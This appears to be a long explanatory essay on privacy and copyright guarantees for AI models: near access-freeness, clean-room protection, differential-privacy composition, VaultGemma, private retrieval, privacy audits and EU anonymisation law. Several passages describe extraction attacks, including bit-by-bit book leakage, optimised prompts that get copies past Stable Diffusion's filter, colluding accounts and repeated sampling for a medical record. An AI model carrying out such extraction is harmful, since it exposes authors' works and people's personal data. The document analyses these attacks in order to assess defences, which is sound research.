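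To get all L bits right with 99% confidence, the user can limit the chance of error to 1/(100L) for each bit, which takes 2 ln(100L)/β² draws per bit. The table applies this to a novel of 500,000 characters stored as 4 million bits. At k = 1 the model always gives the correct bit, so one draw per bit is enough.

| k | Chance of the correct bit | Draws per bit | Time at 1,000 draws a second |
|---|---|---|---|
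| 0.01 | 50.35% | About 819,000 | 104 years |
| 0.1 | 53.6% | About 7,700 | About a year |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 67 minutes |

This is the averaging attack on a noisy database, applied to a book. No single answer comes close to copying anything, so checking each answer separately would reveal no problem.

Cohen concludes that near access-freeness does not compose. More precisely, its bound weakens as answers accumulate, and the definition doesn't limit their number. Multiplying the inequality over m answers shows that any sequence of them is at most 2^(mk) times as likely as under the safe model, so the k's add up, much as epsilons do. At k = 0.01, the 190,000 draws for one bit have a total k of 1,900, which guarantees nothing.

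The theorem is about models deliberately built to leak. It doesn't show that ordinary training hides a book in slightly biased answers, and Cohen grants that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. But the definition admits models built to leak, which it ought to exclude because it is meant to certify that a model won't enable copying. The one-bit answers are only for simplicity, since a model could hide the same bias in a numerical code computed from ordinary text. *The Access–Similarity Lens*, by Saha, Huang and colleagues, extends the result to an attacker who wants one particular work.

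### Attacks on image generators

The evidence from real models is less clear. In *VA3*, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) attacked a version of CP-k on the image generator Stable Diffusion. They further trained the generator on two image collections, with five target images for each, and repeated each target until it made up 1% of its half of the data. The attacker requested many images and kept the one most like the target.

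In a test on a collection of Pokémon pictures, the system was set to accept only 5% of its outputs. With the target's original caption as the prompt, a single try produced a copy 0.40% of the time, and a run of 100 tries produced at least one copy 13.64% of the time. Prompts optimised to get past the filter raised these figures to 8.52% and 77.36%. Finding such prompts required full access to the models, but anyone could reuse the prompts afterwards.

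If every target had a 0.40% chance of being copied on each try, at least one of 100 independent tries would succeed about 33% of the time. The lower result probably means that some targets were much easier to copy than others. On the second collection, at the strictest setting, the original captions produced no copies even with 500 tries.

Cohen considers the single-try rates more important than the effect of repetition. If the guarantee had kept the chance of copying negligible for each prompt, 100 tries would have made no practical difference. The attack therefore mainly suggests that CP-k can fail on a single prompt.

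Cohen also notes some uncertainties in the results of Li, Shen and Kawaguchi. They fixed the share of outputs accepted instead of fixing k, so the theorem about CP-k doesn't directly apply to their version. They also didn't test a model with one small k for all prompts. Their attacker already knows the target, which in principle allows trivial attacks such as describing it in full, but their prompts were too short for that. Cohen still regards the results as strong evidence of weaknesses in CP-k. Saha and colleagues likewise found that CP-k barely reduced the success of reconstruction attacks on Stable Diffusion and a Llama language model.

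### Counting the bits in text

Researchers still design systems around near access-freeness. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) blends a capable model with a safe one at each token and limits how far the blend can diverge from the safe model. The guarantee covers a whole answer, but it limits an average measure of divergence, which is weaker than a limit on every output. In tests, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models.

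The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result suggests, because the allowance grows with every token. Vijayavallabh calculates that at the published setting, a 200-token answer has an allowance of about 866 bits. The safe model's chance of writing a typical 64-token passage is about 2⁻²⁹⁵, so an allowance of about 295 bits is enough to let a model reproduce it with certainty. The allowance was large enough to allow this for all 758 passages, so the guarantee excluded none of them, even for one prompt.

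Vijayavallabh's alternative draws 64 complete answers from the safe model and returns the best. No answer can then be more than 64 times as likely as under the safe model, so k is 6 bits however long the answer is. After 10,000 prompts, the chance that any single answer contains a typical 50-token passage is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

The guarantee doesn't cover combined answers. Each choice among 64 drafts can convey up to 6 bits, and the 50-token passage amounts to about 231 bits, so a program secretly designed to help the user could encode the passage in its choices over many answers. A limit of 38 answers would keep the total below 231 bits, but everyone who might pool their results would have to share that limit. No limit is needed in practice if the program doesn't know the work and takes no instructions from the user, but the proof can't establish that a program meets these conditions.

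This method also can't produce anything the safe model wouldn't write. The largest safe model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks has 7 billion parameters and is far less capable than the leading models.

### Protecting the user's finished work

Cohen's replacement, *clean-room copyright protection*, applies to the work a user ends up with after any number of prompts. The name comes from engineers' practice of building a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original.

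The definition uses a hypothetical in which the same user works with a model whose training data excluded a copyrighted work C and everything derived from it. The user is *β-blameless* if, for every such C, the chance of copying C in this hypothetical is at most β. The same limit covers copyrighted works that were never in the training data. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any copyrighted work with the real model. Someone who sets out to copy a book from memory isn't blameless, so the guarantee doesn't protect them.

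Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the data are *golden*, meaning that at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. Removing a work then removes at most one training item, so the chance of copying that work can differ between the real and imagined settings by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. The user's later prompts are post-processing and don't weaken this bound. Adding up the risks for the N copyrighted works represented in the data, and allowing β for all other works, gives

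κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ.

Suppose ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0. Somebody writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who accepts only a one-in-a-billion risk needs about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen's paper gives roughly 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which are too large for the theorem to guarantee risks that low. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, which might be enough for the toast but not for the novel.

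Smaller collections work better. With 20,000 works and β = 10⁻⁹, κ is about 0.3%. But δ also has to be very small, because a δ of 10⁻⁵, the value Saha and colleagues used in their experiments, would add 20 percentage points.

Making a dataset golden requires more than removing duplicates, because it can't include both an album cover and a parody of it. Cohen thinks this curation is feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for the data used to train a large model from scratch. A developer could fine-tune an existing model on a golden dataset, but the guarantee would not cover what that model had already memorised.

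Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule for deciding who pays when copying occurs. The provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could determine by examining the data.

The definition covers all of a user's prompts but only one finished work, so the risk still adds up over many works and many users.

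## Differential privacy in the model's weights and in its answers

Cohen's clean-room protection holds over any number of prompts because the model is trained with differential privacy. A developer can instead train the model in the ordinary way and make each answer differentially private. Both approaches rely on the same inequality, but the total epsilon is fixed once private training ends, whereas with private answers it grows with each question.

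### Why questions to a privately trained model cost nothing

In ordinary training, the developer repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes how each would change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and applies the average change. *DP-SGD*, the standard method of private training, also caps the size of each example's change and adds random noise to the total. Each step uses the data again, so the developer adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to get an ε for the finished model.

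Anything users then do with the model is post-processing. To see why this is free, let M be the training algorithm and let f be any procedure that uses the trained model but not the training data, such as asking it a million questions. For any set S of results, let T be the set of models from which f produces a result in S. Then

Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] = e^ε × Pr[f(M(x′)) ∈ S].

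This proof does not depend on the number of questions. The bound also holds for someone who downloads the weights, runs beam search on them or fine-tunes the model on other data.

### How the epsilons of separate answers add up

If the system computes each answer from the sensitive data, the epsilons add up by Steinke's basic rule, so a hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 10.

The basic rule assumes the worst case. In Steinke's example, a system adds separate random noise to each of k counts, and the total privacy loss reaches its maximum only if the noise is positive every time. The chance of that is 2^−k, or about one in 10³⁰ for a hundred counts. A publisher that accepts a small δ can ignore such unlikely events and prove a smaller total loss.

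Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan's *advanced composition* theorem of 2010 does this. As Burnat (2026) states it in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, m answers that are each ε₀-differentially private are together (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε = ε₀√(2m ln(1/δ)) + mε₀(e^ε₀ − 1).

Steinke proves a tighter version, in which the second term is only mε₀²/2. The table gives the totals for ε₀ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

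| Answers | Basic rule | Advanced rule (2010) | Steinke's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 | 103 |

All three are valid upper bounds, so the publisher can use the lowest. For ten answers, that is the basic rule.

The advanced rule works because the noise in an answer sometimes leads an attacker towards the truth and sometimes away from it. The privacy loss from one answer can be as high as 0.1, but on average it is at most 0.005. Over 10,000 answers the averages add up to at most 50, and the rest of Steinke's 103 allows for chance variation. The sum of the averages grows in proportion to the number of answers, so it eventually makes up most of the total. Advanced composition therefore only delays the failure, and a total ε of 103 is too large to give a useful guarantee.

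It also helps only when each answer is already well protected. Zhang (2026) points out in *From One Query to Many* that the 2010 formula never beats simple addition once ε₀ reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. For a hundred answers at ε₀ = 2, even the best possible general rule reduces the total only from 200 to 199.6.

To set a privacy budget, the operator applies these rules in reverse, fixing a total ε and dividing it among the expected answers. To publish 100 counts with a total ε of 1 under the basic rule, the operator must add noise with a standard deviation of about 141 to each count. By Steinke's formulas, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 54 is enough if the operator accepts a δ of one in a million. For 10,000 counts, the standard deviations are about 14,100 and 540.

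### Adaptive questions and shared budgets

A real attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, as in the attack on Diffix. Both the basic and advanced rules still hold in this case, because the bound on each answer applies to any question the attacker might ask. The next answer can therefore multiply the ratio of probabilities by at most another e^ε₀. If every answer uses the same amount of the privacy budget, the system's eventual refusal also reveals nothing about the data, because it depends only on how many questions people have asked.

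The budget has to cover everyone who might share answers. Burnat considers a company whose staff use an AI system that searches company documents. Each account has its own budget of ε = 1, and the system protects its searches with fresh normally distributed noise. If one person controls ten accounts, or ten colleagues pool their answers, the total ε is about 3.2. For fifty accounts it is about 7.1. Including a smaller term in Burnat's bound would raise these totals to at most 3.9 and 10.7. If nothing is known about how the system protects each account, only the basic rule applies, and the totals are 10 and 50.

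A single budget for the whole dataset is safest, but then one user's questions use up the budget for everyone else, as with query auditing. *DProvDB* (2023) presents a database system with a limit for each analyst and another for all analysts together, in case they collude. Burnat would set a maximum number of colluding accounts and look for signs of larger groups, but concedes that a group may escape detection by varying its questions.

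### VaultGemma and repeated secrets

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD. At its release it was the largest open-weight model of this kind. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Suppose one sequence contains a person's randomly assigned nine-digit identity number, which appears nowhere else in the data. An attacker asks the model as many questions as they like, then guesses the number once. If the sequence had been left out, the guess would have a one in a billion chance of being right. With it included, the chance is at most e² × 10⁻⁹ + δ, or about one in 130 million.

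The guarantee weakens if the number appears in several sequences. Removing m sequences one at a time takes m steps, and each step can change the probabilities by a factor of e^ε. This property, called *group privacy*, gives a total of mε. The δ grows even faster, to

δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((m−1)ε)).

For VaultGemma this gives:

| Sequences containing the number | ε | e^ε | δ | Highest chance of a correct guess |
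|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 130 million |
| 3 | 6 | 400 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.8% | About 1 in 2 |

These are upper limits, and the real chances may be much lower. But five copies are enough to make a strong guarantee weak, and with ten there is almost no guarantee left.

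Copies of documents are common. Sinha and colleagues treat repeated sequences as separate units, and their sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. Other websites may also have copied the document. A person who appears in many documents has the same problem, even if none is a duplicate.

The guarantee also covers only the data in the private training run. If a hospital pastes a patient's notes into VaultGemma's prompt, the model can repeat them word for word. It can also repeat documents that a system retrieves while answering. Sinha and colleagues add that private fine-tuning, like fine-tuning on a golden dataset, leaves the original training data unprotected.

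### What private training costs

Google Research's *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model, explains that the noise added for differential privacy makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computing. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, and its training ran on 2,048 chips.

Sinha and colleagues compare its test scores (in per cent) with those of Gemma 3, a Google model trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019:

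| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

They conclude that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Private models also get more facts wrong. For text about AI, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy of 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. VaultGemma uses the data and design of the earlier Gemma 2, which may explain some of the difference from Gemma 3, so these comparisons probably overstate the effect of privacy itself.

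Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training passages and found no memorised text, exact or approximate. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared had memorised some. Such a test can miss text that a model produces only once in thousands of samples, but the proven bound doesn't depend on the test.

### Private prediction

With *private prediction*, the operator keeps the weights secret and protects only the outputs. This suits a commercial chatbot, whose users never see the weights. A common method splits the sensitive data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and adds noise to the models' vote on the next token. Each record can affect only one model's vote.

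Every token uses some of the budget, and a single answer may have hundreds of tokens. *PMixED*, one such system, protects each token by pulling the private models' predictions towards those of a public model that never saw the sensitive data. If the same budget has to last for more tokens, the system has to pull the predictions closer to the public model's. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) tested PMixED with a small GPT-2 model and Wikipedia text. PMixED kept at most 56% of the benefit of the private data, and only 1% to 3% when the budget had to last for a million tokens, or just 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each.

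Their own method kept 98% of its benefit even at a million tokens, but it relies on a different guarantee, *PAC privacy*. They trained 128 models on overlapping halves of the data and chose one of these halves at random as the secret. PAC privacy limits what the outputs reveal about that choice. When all the models agree on the next token, publishing it reveals nothing about the choice, so the system adds no noise. After a million tokens, an attacker judging whether a record was in the chosen half would be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

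This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a model can repeat a secret without revealing which half was chosen. In one test, attackers could not tell whether the chosen model had memorised a planted string, but the system produced the string at about the same rate either way. Unlike differential privacy, PAC privacy doesn't limit how much adding the string to the data could raise the chance of producing it.

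A related approach protects sensitive documents in the prompt. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the basic procedure, in which the system puts each document in a separate copy of the prompt, gets a prediction for the next token from each copy, and combines the predictions with differential privacy. In *InvisibleInk*, Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025) also get a prediction without any document. They limit and average only the differences between that prediction and the ones made with documents, so the system doesn't use up privacy budget on ordinary grammar and general knowledge. Their method needs less than four to eight times the computation of ordinary text generation, compared with at least a hundred times for the previous best method. The privacy loss still increases with every token.

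### Private retrieval

Many AI systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then give them to the model with the question. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. A private version can divide the retrieved documents into groups, have the model predict the next word using each group separately, and output the winner of a noisy majority vote.

Such systems often use an ε of about 10 for one answer, which adds up to 1,000 for a hundred answers. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this total by giving each document its own privacy budget. A question counts against a document's budget only if the document is relevant enough to pass a threshold, and the system stops using a document once its budget runs out. In the paper's main tests, each document could contribute to only one answer, so the total ε was 10 however many questions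 people asked.

With a hundred questions, their methods usually did better than the same language models without retrieval. The standard method, which adds up the privacy loss from every answer, needed a total ε of more than 1,000 to do as well.

The drawback is that the system runs out of useful documents. If somebody repeats a question, every answer after the first may be poor. Zhang calculates that a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of being used up after about seventy questions, and a document relevant to 25% of questions after fewer than three. Wu and colleagues suggest adding earlier answers to the collection, which causes no further privacy loss because those answers are already private. This would help with repeated questions but not with new ones about the same documents.

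Sampling is less useful here than it would be for Anthropic's studies. Wu and colleagues drew a random sample of documents before each search, which reduces ε but also leaves out most of the few documents that could answer the question. The results were worse than with no retrieval.

Zhang identifies two further limits. The guarantee covers the answers but not the sources, so a system that displays the documents it used has no meaningful differential privacy for them. The unit of protection is also usually one document, so a patient with twenty records, each protected at ε = 10, has a total ε of 200. If δ is 10⁻⁴ for one document, the formula gives a δ of about 2.2 for two documents, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

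An operator can keep privacy loss from accumulating by creating a differentially private synthetic collection once and searching only that. Like Urania's summaries, the synthetic documents are already differentially private, so answering any number of questions from them is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. One such system, DP-SynRAG, has ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻³. But later answers cannot use anything the synthetic documents leave out. When Wu and colleagues tried a different method of creating synthetic documents, it often did worse than no retrieval even at ε = 200.

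### Unlimited private predictions in theory

In some settings a system can answer an unlimited number of questions privately without publishing a private model. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that sort items into two classes, such as spam and not spam. Naor and colleagues prove that such a system needs at least as much data as private training does if it relies only on its original training data. To need less, it has to keep learning from new data, and they use the questions it receives for this.

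Their method works in rounds:

1. The system divides its labelled examples into small sets and trains an ordinary classifier on each.
2. It answers each question with a private vote among the classifiers. A clear majority costs little privacy, because one changed vote wouldn't alter the result.
3. At the end of the round, it privately relabels the items people asked about and uses them as the training data for the next round.

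With enough initial examples, each round produces more training data than it started with, so the original records don't have to support an endless series of votes. But the questions now influence later answers, so the privacy definition requires the system to protect them as well as the original records.

The privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses every question, but accuracy is guaranteed only if the questions resemble the training data. An attacker could therefore make the system useless without breaching anyone's privacy. The general method makes unlimited private answers possible in principle but is too slow to be practical, though faster versions exist for some simple tasks. A chatbot that writes text and faces deliberately unusual questions is a much harder case.

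### Are practical epsilons too large to mean much?

An ε of 8 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 3,000. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, call the worst-case implications of such values dubious, but explain that developers use them because smaller values reduce accuracy. In one comparison of private training methods on a standard image-recognition test, the best accuracy was 60% at ε ≈ 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Ordinary training exceeds 99% on the same test.

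Defenders of large epsilons can reply that the proofs assume an unrealistically strong attacker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that the analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step. Actual leakage might therefore be much lower than the proven bound.

Researchers test this with *audits*. They train models with and without a planted example, called a *canary*, and measure how well an attack can tell the difference. *SnapAudit* (2025) gives the standard formula, which estimates ε as ln((TPR − δ) / FPR), where TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates. If an attack detects the canary in 40% of the models trained with it and raises a false alarm in 1% of those trained without it, ε is at least ln 40, or about 3.7, if δ is negligible. In practice, auditors use cautious estimates of both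 rates to allow for chance.

Modi and colleagues report that audits of DP-SGD have often come within 30% of the proven bound, which gives little support to the idea that the proofs are far too pessimistic. Some of these audits gave the attacker unrealistic control over training, but others came close when the attacker had access only to the final model.

Other audits find very little leakage. In one setting, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an estimate of 0.086 for a language model trained with ε = 5. But an audit gives only a lower bound, and a weak attack produces a low estimate even if the model leaks a lot. The number of tests also limits how high the estimate can go. If an audit tests 1,000 models trained without the canary and gets no false alarms, the false positive rate could still be about 0.3% at 95% confidence. By the standard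 formula, even a perfect attack could then not show an ε above about 5.8.

Modi and colleagues also show that a low estimate can be ambiguous. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual examples during training, including the canaries. The estimates fell to nearly zero, while the proven bound stayed the same. They acknowledge that either the filtered models leak less or existing audits can't detect the leakage.

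Results from attacks on retrieval systems need the same caution. Wu and colleagues tested an attack that asks thirty questions about a document to find out whether it is in the collection. They measured the chance that the attack ranks a document in the collection above one that isn't, which would be 50% by guessing. The chance was about 60% without protection and about 50% with their methods at ε = 10. Zhang points out that ε = 10 would allow a figure as high as 99.995%, whereas ε = 1 would limit it to 73%. The 50% result is therefore evidence about one attack on one collection and doesn't follow from the guarantee.

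The proven ε isn't a complete measure of practical risk either, since *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) finds that models with the same ε can leak different amounts. But it limits even attacks that nobody has invented yet. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, that limit is meaningful for a secret in a single sequence, however many times people query the model. At the ε of 10 common in private retrieval, most of the reassurance comes from the failure of known attacks, and a better attack could succeed.

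## European law on when a dataset or an AI model is anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to *personal data*, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, and does not regulate anonymous information. It has no scale like epsilon. An organisation needs no legal basis to use or share anonymous data, and does not have to answer requests to access or delete it.

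The label can matter even more to an AI developer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discusses unlawfully trained models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board says the GDPR doesn't apply to running such a model if the developer makes it anonymous and can show that running it involves no personal data.

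A person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a method doesn't count if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, for example because the method would take disproportionate effort. The risk therefore doesn't have to be zero, but no court or regulator has set a general numerical threshold for "insignificant".

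### The three criteria

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) updates regulators' advice from 2014. It sets three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect their rights or interests and that general knowledge wouldn't reveal.

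Data that meet all three are anonymous. If they fail one, they need further analysis and may still be anonymous. Anthropic drew on this draft for the privacy standard of Anthropic Insights.

A publisher can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the *contextual approach*, it works out who might get the data and what each of them could do with it. Under the *simplified approach*, it ignores these differences and assumes that anyone could have the access and extra information that an attack needs. The simplified approach may lead a publisher to treat anonymous data as personal. Under the contextual approach, the publisher may not know what others can do, and so may treat personal data as anonymous.

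In one of the draft's examples, a research institute has a table of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. A friend who knows that a patient is in the table might work out the diagnosis. The institute keeps the table secure and reasons that, even if it leaked, it would be extremely unlikely to reach anyone who knows which patients are in it. Alice's employer has that kind of knowledge, and the hospitals could not have ruled the employer out once they had published their tables.

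The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify people. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident. An assessor may still weigh the resources an attack would take against the value of what it would reveal.

### k-anonymity, successive releases and queries

The draft doesn't specify when to use k-anonymity or differential privacy, as the commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* points out, but the criteria affect both.

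A k-anonymous table can fail the first criterion. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes an example from the draft in which five patient records each have a unique combination of sex, birth date, postcode and disease. The disease counts as one of the attributes, whereas k-anonymity covers only the quasi-identifiers. The first hospital's table was 4-anonymous, but only one record in Alice's group had AIDS, so that record would be unique. According to the draft, an attacker may also learn something without finding the right record, particularly if nearly all the matching records share a value.

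To test for inference, the draft suggests comparing the published data with a version produced without one person's records. If an inference about that person works equally well from both versions, it doesn't depend on their data. Differential privacy starts from the same comparison, but the draft's test is only whether beliefs would be "significantly different", with no equivalent of epsilon.

The draft has no separate rule for successive releases, but under it publishers should consider outside datasets that somebody might combine with their own. A publisher that links two datasets should test the combined data against the criteria again, and the two hospitals' tables would fail that test.

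This leaves open what the first hospital should do about a table that doesn't exist yet. The EDPB recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment, and says that data become personal again if the risk is no longer insignificant. Reassessment helps a hospital that controls access to its data, but it can't undo publication. At an event the EDPB (2026) held before drafting the guidelines, participants said that anonymity is difficult to assess as organisations share and mix datasets.

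The draft describes differencing almost as it occurs in query databases. In its example, a company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report says that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both the published total and the report can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

The EDPB adds that more sophisticated versions can use query systems and often combine several sets of statistics from the same original data. It also mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models. Prompting a model to reveal new information about a particular person can violate the third criterion. But the draft's discussion of query systems and AI models doesn't limit the number of queries or explain how to add up the risk from many of them.

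### The test for AI models

Opinion 28/2024 answers questions from the Irish regulator about models trained on personal data. The EDPB concluded that such models are not always anonymous, because training data can remain in their parameters even if the models weren't designed to reveal it. A model built to provide personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

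For other models, regulators decide case by case. Two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. that somebody could extract personal data directly from the model; and
2. that somebody could obtain personal data from queries, intentionally or not.

A low average extraction rate is therefore not enough if the model readily reveals one person's data. Both likelihoods depend on the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

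The Opinion doesn't say whether the second likelihood is for one query or for all the queries an attacker has the time and money to make. Counting all the queries fits the text better. Asking again takes less time and money than most other means, and considering an attacker's time and costs would make little sense if the attacker could ask only once. The EDPB also says that a public model may need more testing than an internal one, because an unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods.

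In one passage that seems stricter still, the EDPB says regulators should check that, with reasonable means, "any output" from a query does not relate to people in the training data. This probably shouldn't be read literally, because the EDPB's own summary of the test refers to insignificant likelihood. A literal reading would prevent a model from counting as anonymous because of a single leak, however improbable.

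### A record that appears once in 100,000 samples

Suppose a model gives a person's medical record in response to a certain prompt once in every 100,000 samples, on average. For a single query, the chance is 0.001%, which many people would call insignificant. With independent samples, repetition changes this quickly:

| Samples | Chance of at least one leak | Time at 1,000 samples a second |
|---|---|---|
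| 1 | 0.001% | Instant |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 second |
| 100,000 | 63% | Under 2 minutes |
| 300,000 | 95% | 5 minutes |

At a tenth of a cent per sample, 300,000 samples cost $300. According to the draft guidelines, time and cost would not generally prevent someone from using existing identification techniques, and AI agents will probably make those techniques cheaper. On the cumulative reading, a public model with this flaw would be hard to call anonymous if an attacker could find the prompt and recognise the record.

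Unless the attacker could check candidates, recognising it might be difficult, since only about three of the 300,000 outputs would contain the true record.

In a similar example in the draft, somebody infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation. One inference is correct, but nobody can tell which, so the technique doesn't violate the third criterion. A developer could use this example to argue that its model is anonymous.

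That argument is weaker under the Opinion, which covers personal data that people obtain unintentionally and recognises that the data may be inaccurate. If a million people each enter the prompt once, about ten will see the record, whether or not they know it is genuine. The draft refers readers to the Opinion for attacks on AI models but doesn't explain how the salary example applies to those attacks.

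The result could be different for an internal model. If ten employees have access and the system limits each to 100 queries in total, the chance of a leak is at most about 1%, even if they all use the right prompt. Neither text says whether 1% is insignificant. The developer would also have to consider whether an employee could copy the model and query it without limit.

### What a developer has to show

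The developer bears the burden of proof. If a regulator can't confirm from the developer's documents that its measures were effective, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The regulator doesn't have to extract anyone's data first.

The Opinion lists evidence that regulators should look for, including:

- how the developer chose its sources and removed unnecessary personal data;
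- whether it used methods such as differential privacy in training;
- what it did to stop personal data from appearing in answers;
- who tested the model, when, how and with what results; and
- measurements of the likelihood of identification under current attacks.

No item on the list is conclusive, and passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks that test covers. The list also does not specify how many times a tester should repeat a prompt.

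A tester who draws 1,000 samples from the model in the example has a 99% chance of seeing no leak. To show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 samples without a leak, and the result applies only to the prompt tested. If attackers could make a million queries and the regulator accepted a total risk of 1%, the leak rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing that by sampling would take about 300 million samples without a leak.

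A developer that has the record can avoid most of this work by directly calculating the probability that the model will output it, as Hayes and colleagues did for training passages, but the result covers only the prompts the developer tries. Differentially private training limits the risk for all prompts and any number of queries, so it is the most relevant item on the list for repeated sampling. The developer would still have to persuade the regulator that its epsilon was small enough and that its unit of protection covered everything about a person.

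### Anonymous to whom?

The main legal disagreement is whether data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The Court of Justice addressed this in a case about comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names.

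The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data. In court, the EDPS (2025) argued that the comments would be personal data even if Deloitte could not possibly access the key. The EDPB supported the EDPS and warned that organisations could otherwise publish coded data or send it abroad without restriction.

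The Court rejected this strict view. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments might be anonymous for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way. But the SRB could identify them, and its duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the data. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment, which had gone against the EDPS, and sent the case back.

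According to the full judgment on Lexploria, cross-checking with other data counts as a means of identification. If Deloitte passed the comments to somebody who might reasonably be able to identify who wrote them, the data would be personal for that transfer and for the new recipient. This rule addresses part of the EDPB's warning, but it requires Deloitte to know what the next recipient could do.

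Supporters of the relative standard make the good practical argument that an organisation cannot inform people individually or answer their requests if it cannot identify them. The commentary *Context Is Not a Loophole* adds that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep using personal data under more complicated rules. However, the relative standard is only as reliable as the assessment of what each recipient knows, and neither of Alice's hospitals knew about the other's table. The simplified approach in the draft guidelines keeps much of the strict view's caution as a voluntary check.

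The disagreement matters little for a public chatbot, because anyone can query it. It matters much more for the internal model with ten users. Under the relative standard, that model could be anonymous for the company even if a determined outsider with unlimited queries could extract the record.

A dispute about Google's search data shows how hard the relative standard is to apply. EU competition rules require Google to share anonymised data with rival search engines, including some AI chatbots. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), accepted in a letter to the European Commission that binding contractual measures could reduce the risk that remains after technical measures, provided the final risk was insignificant. In *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, Rijo (2026) reports that the lawyer Peter Craddock objected that this position is looser than the draft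 guidelines.

Both texts allow contracts to supplement technical measures but not replace them, so they are closer on contracts than that objection suggests. The letter's description of the click data as "highly unique" is the harder problem. MediaLaws' *Search data privacy and the limits of heuristics* criticises the Commission's preliminary plan because it would share individual records every day without a formal model such as k-anonymity. But k-anonymity alone would not have protected people who appeared in the data on successive days.

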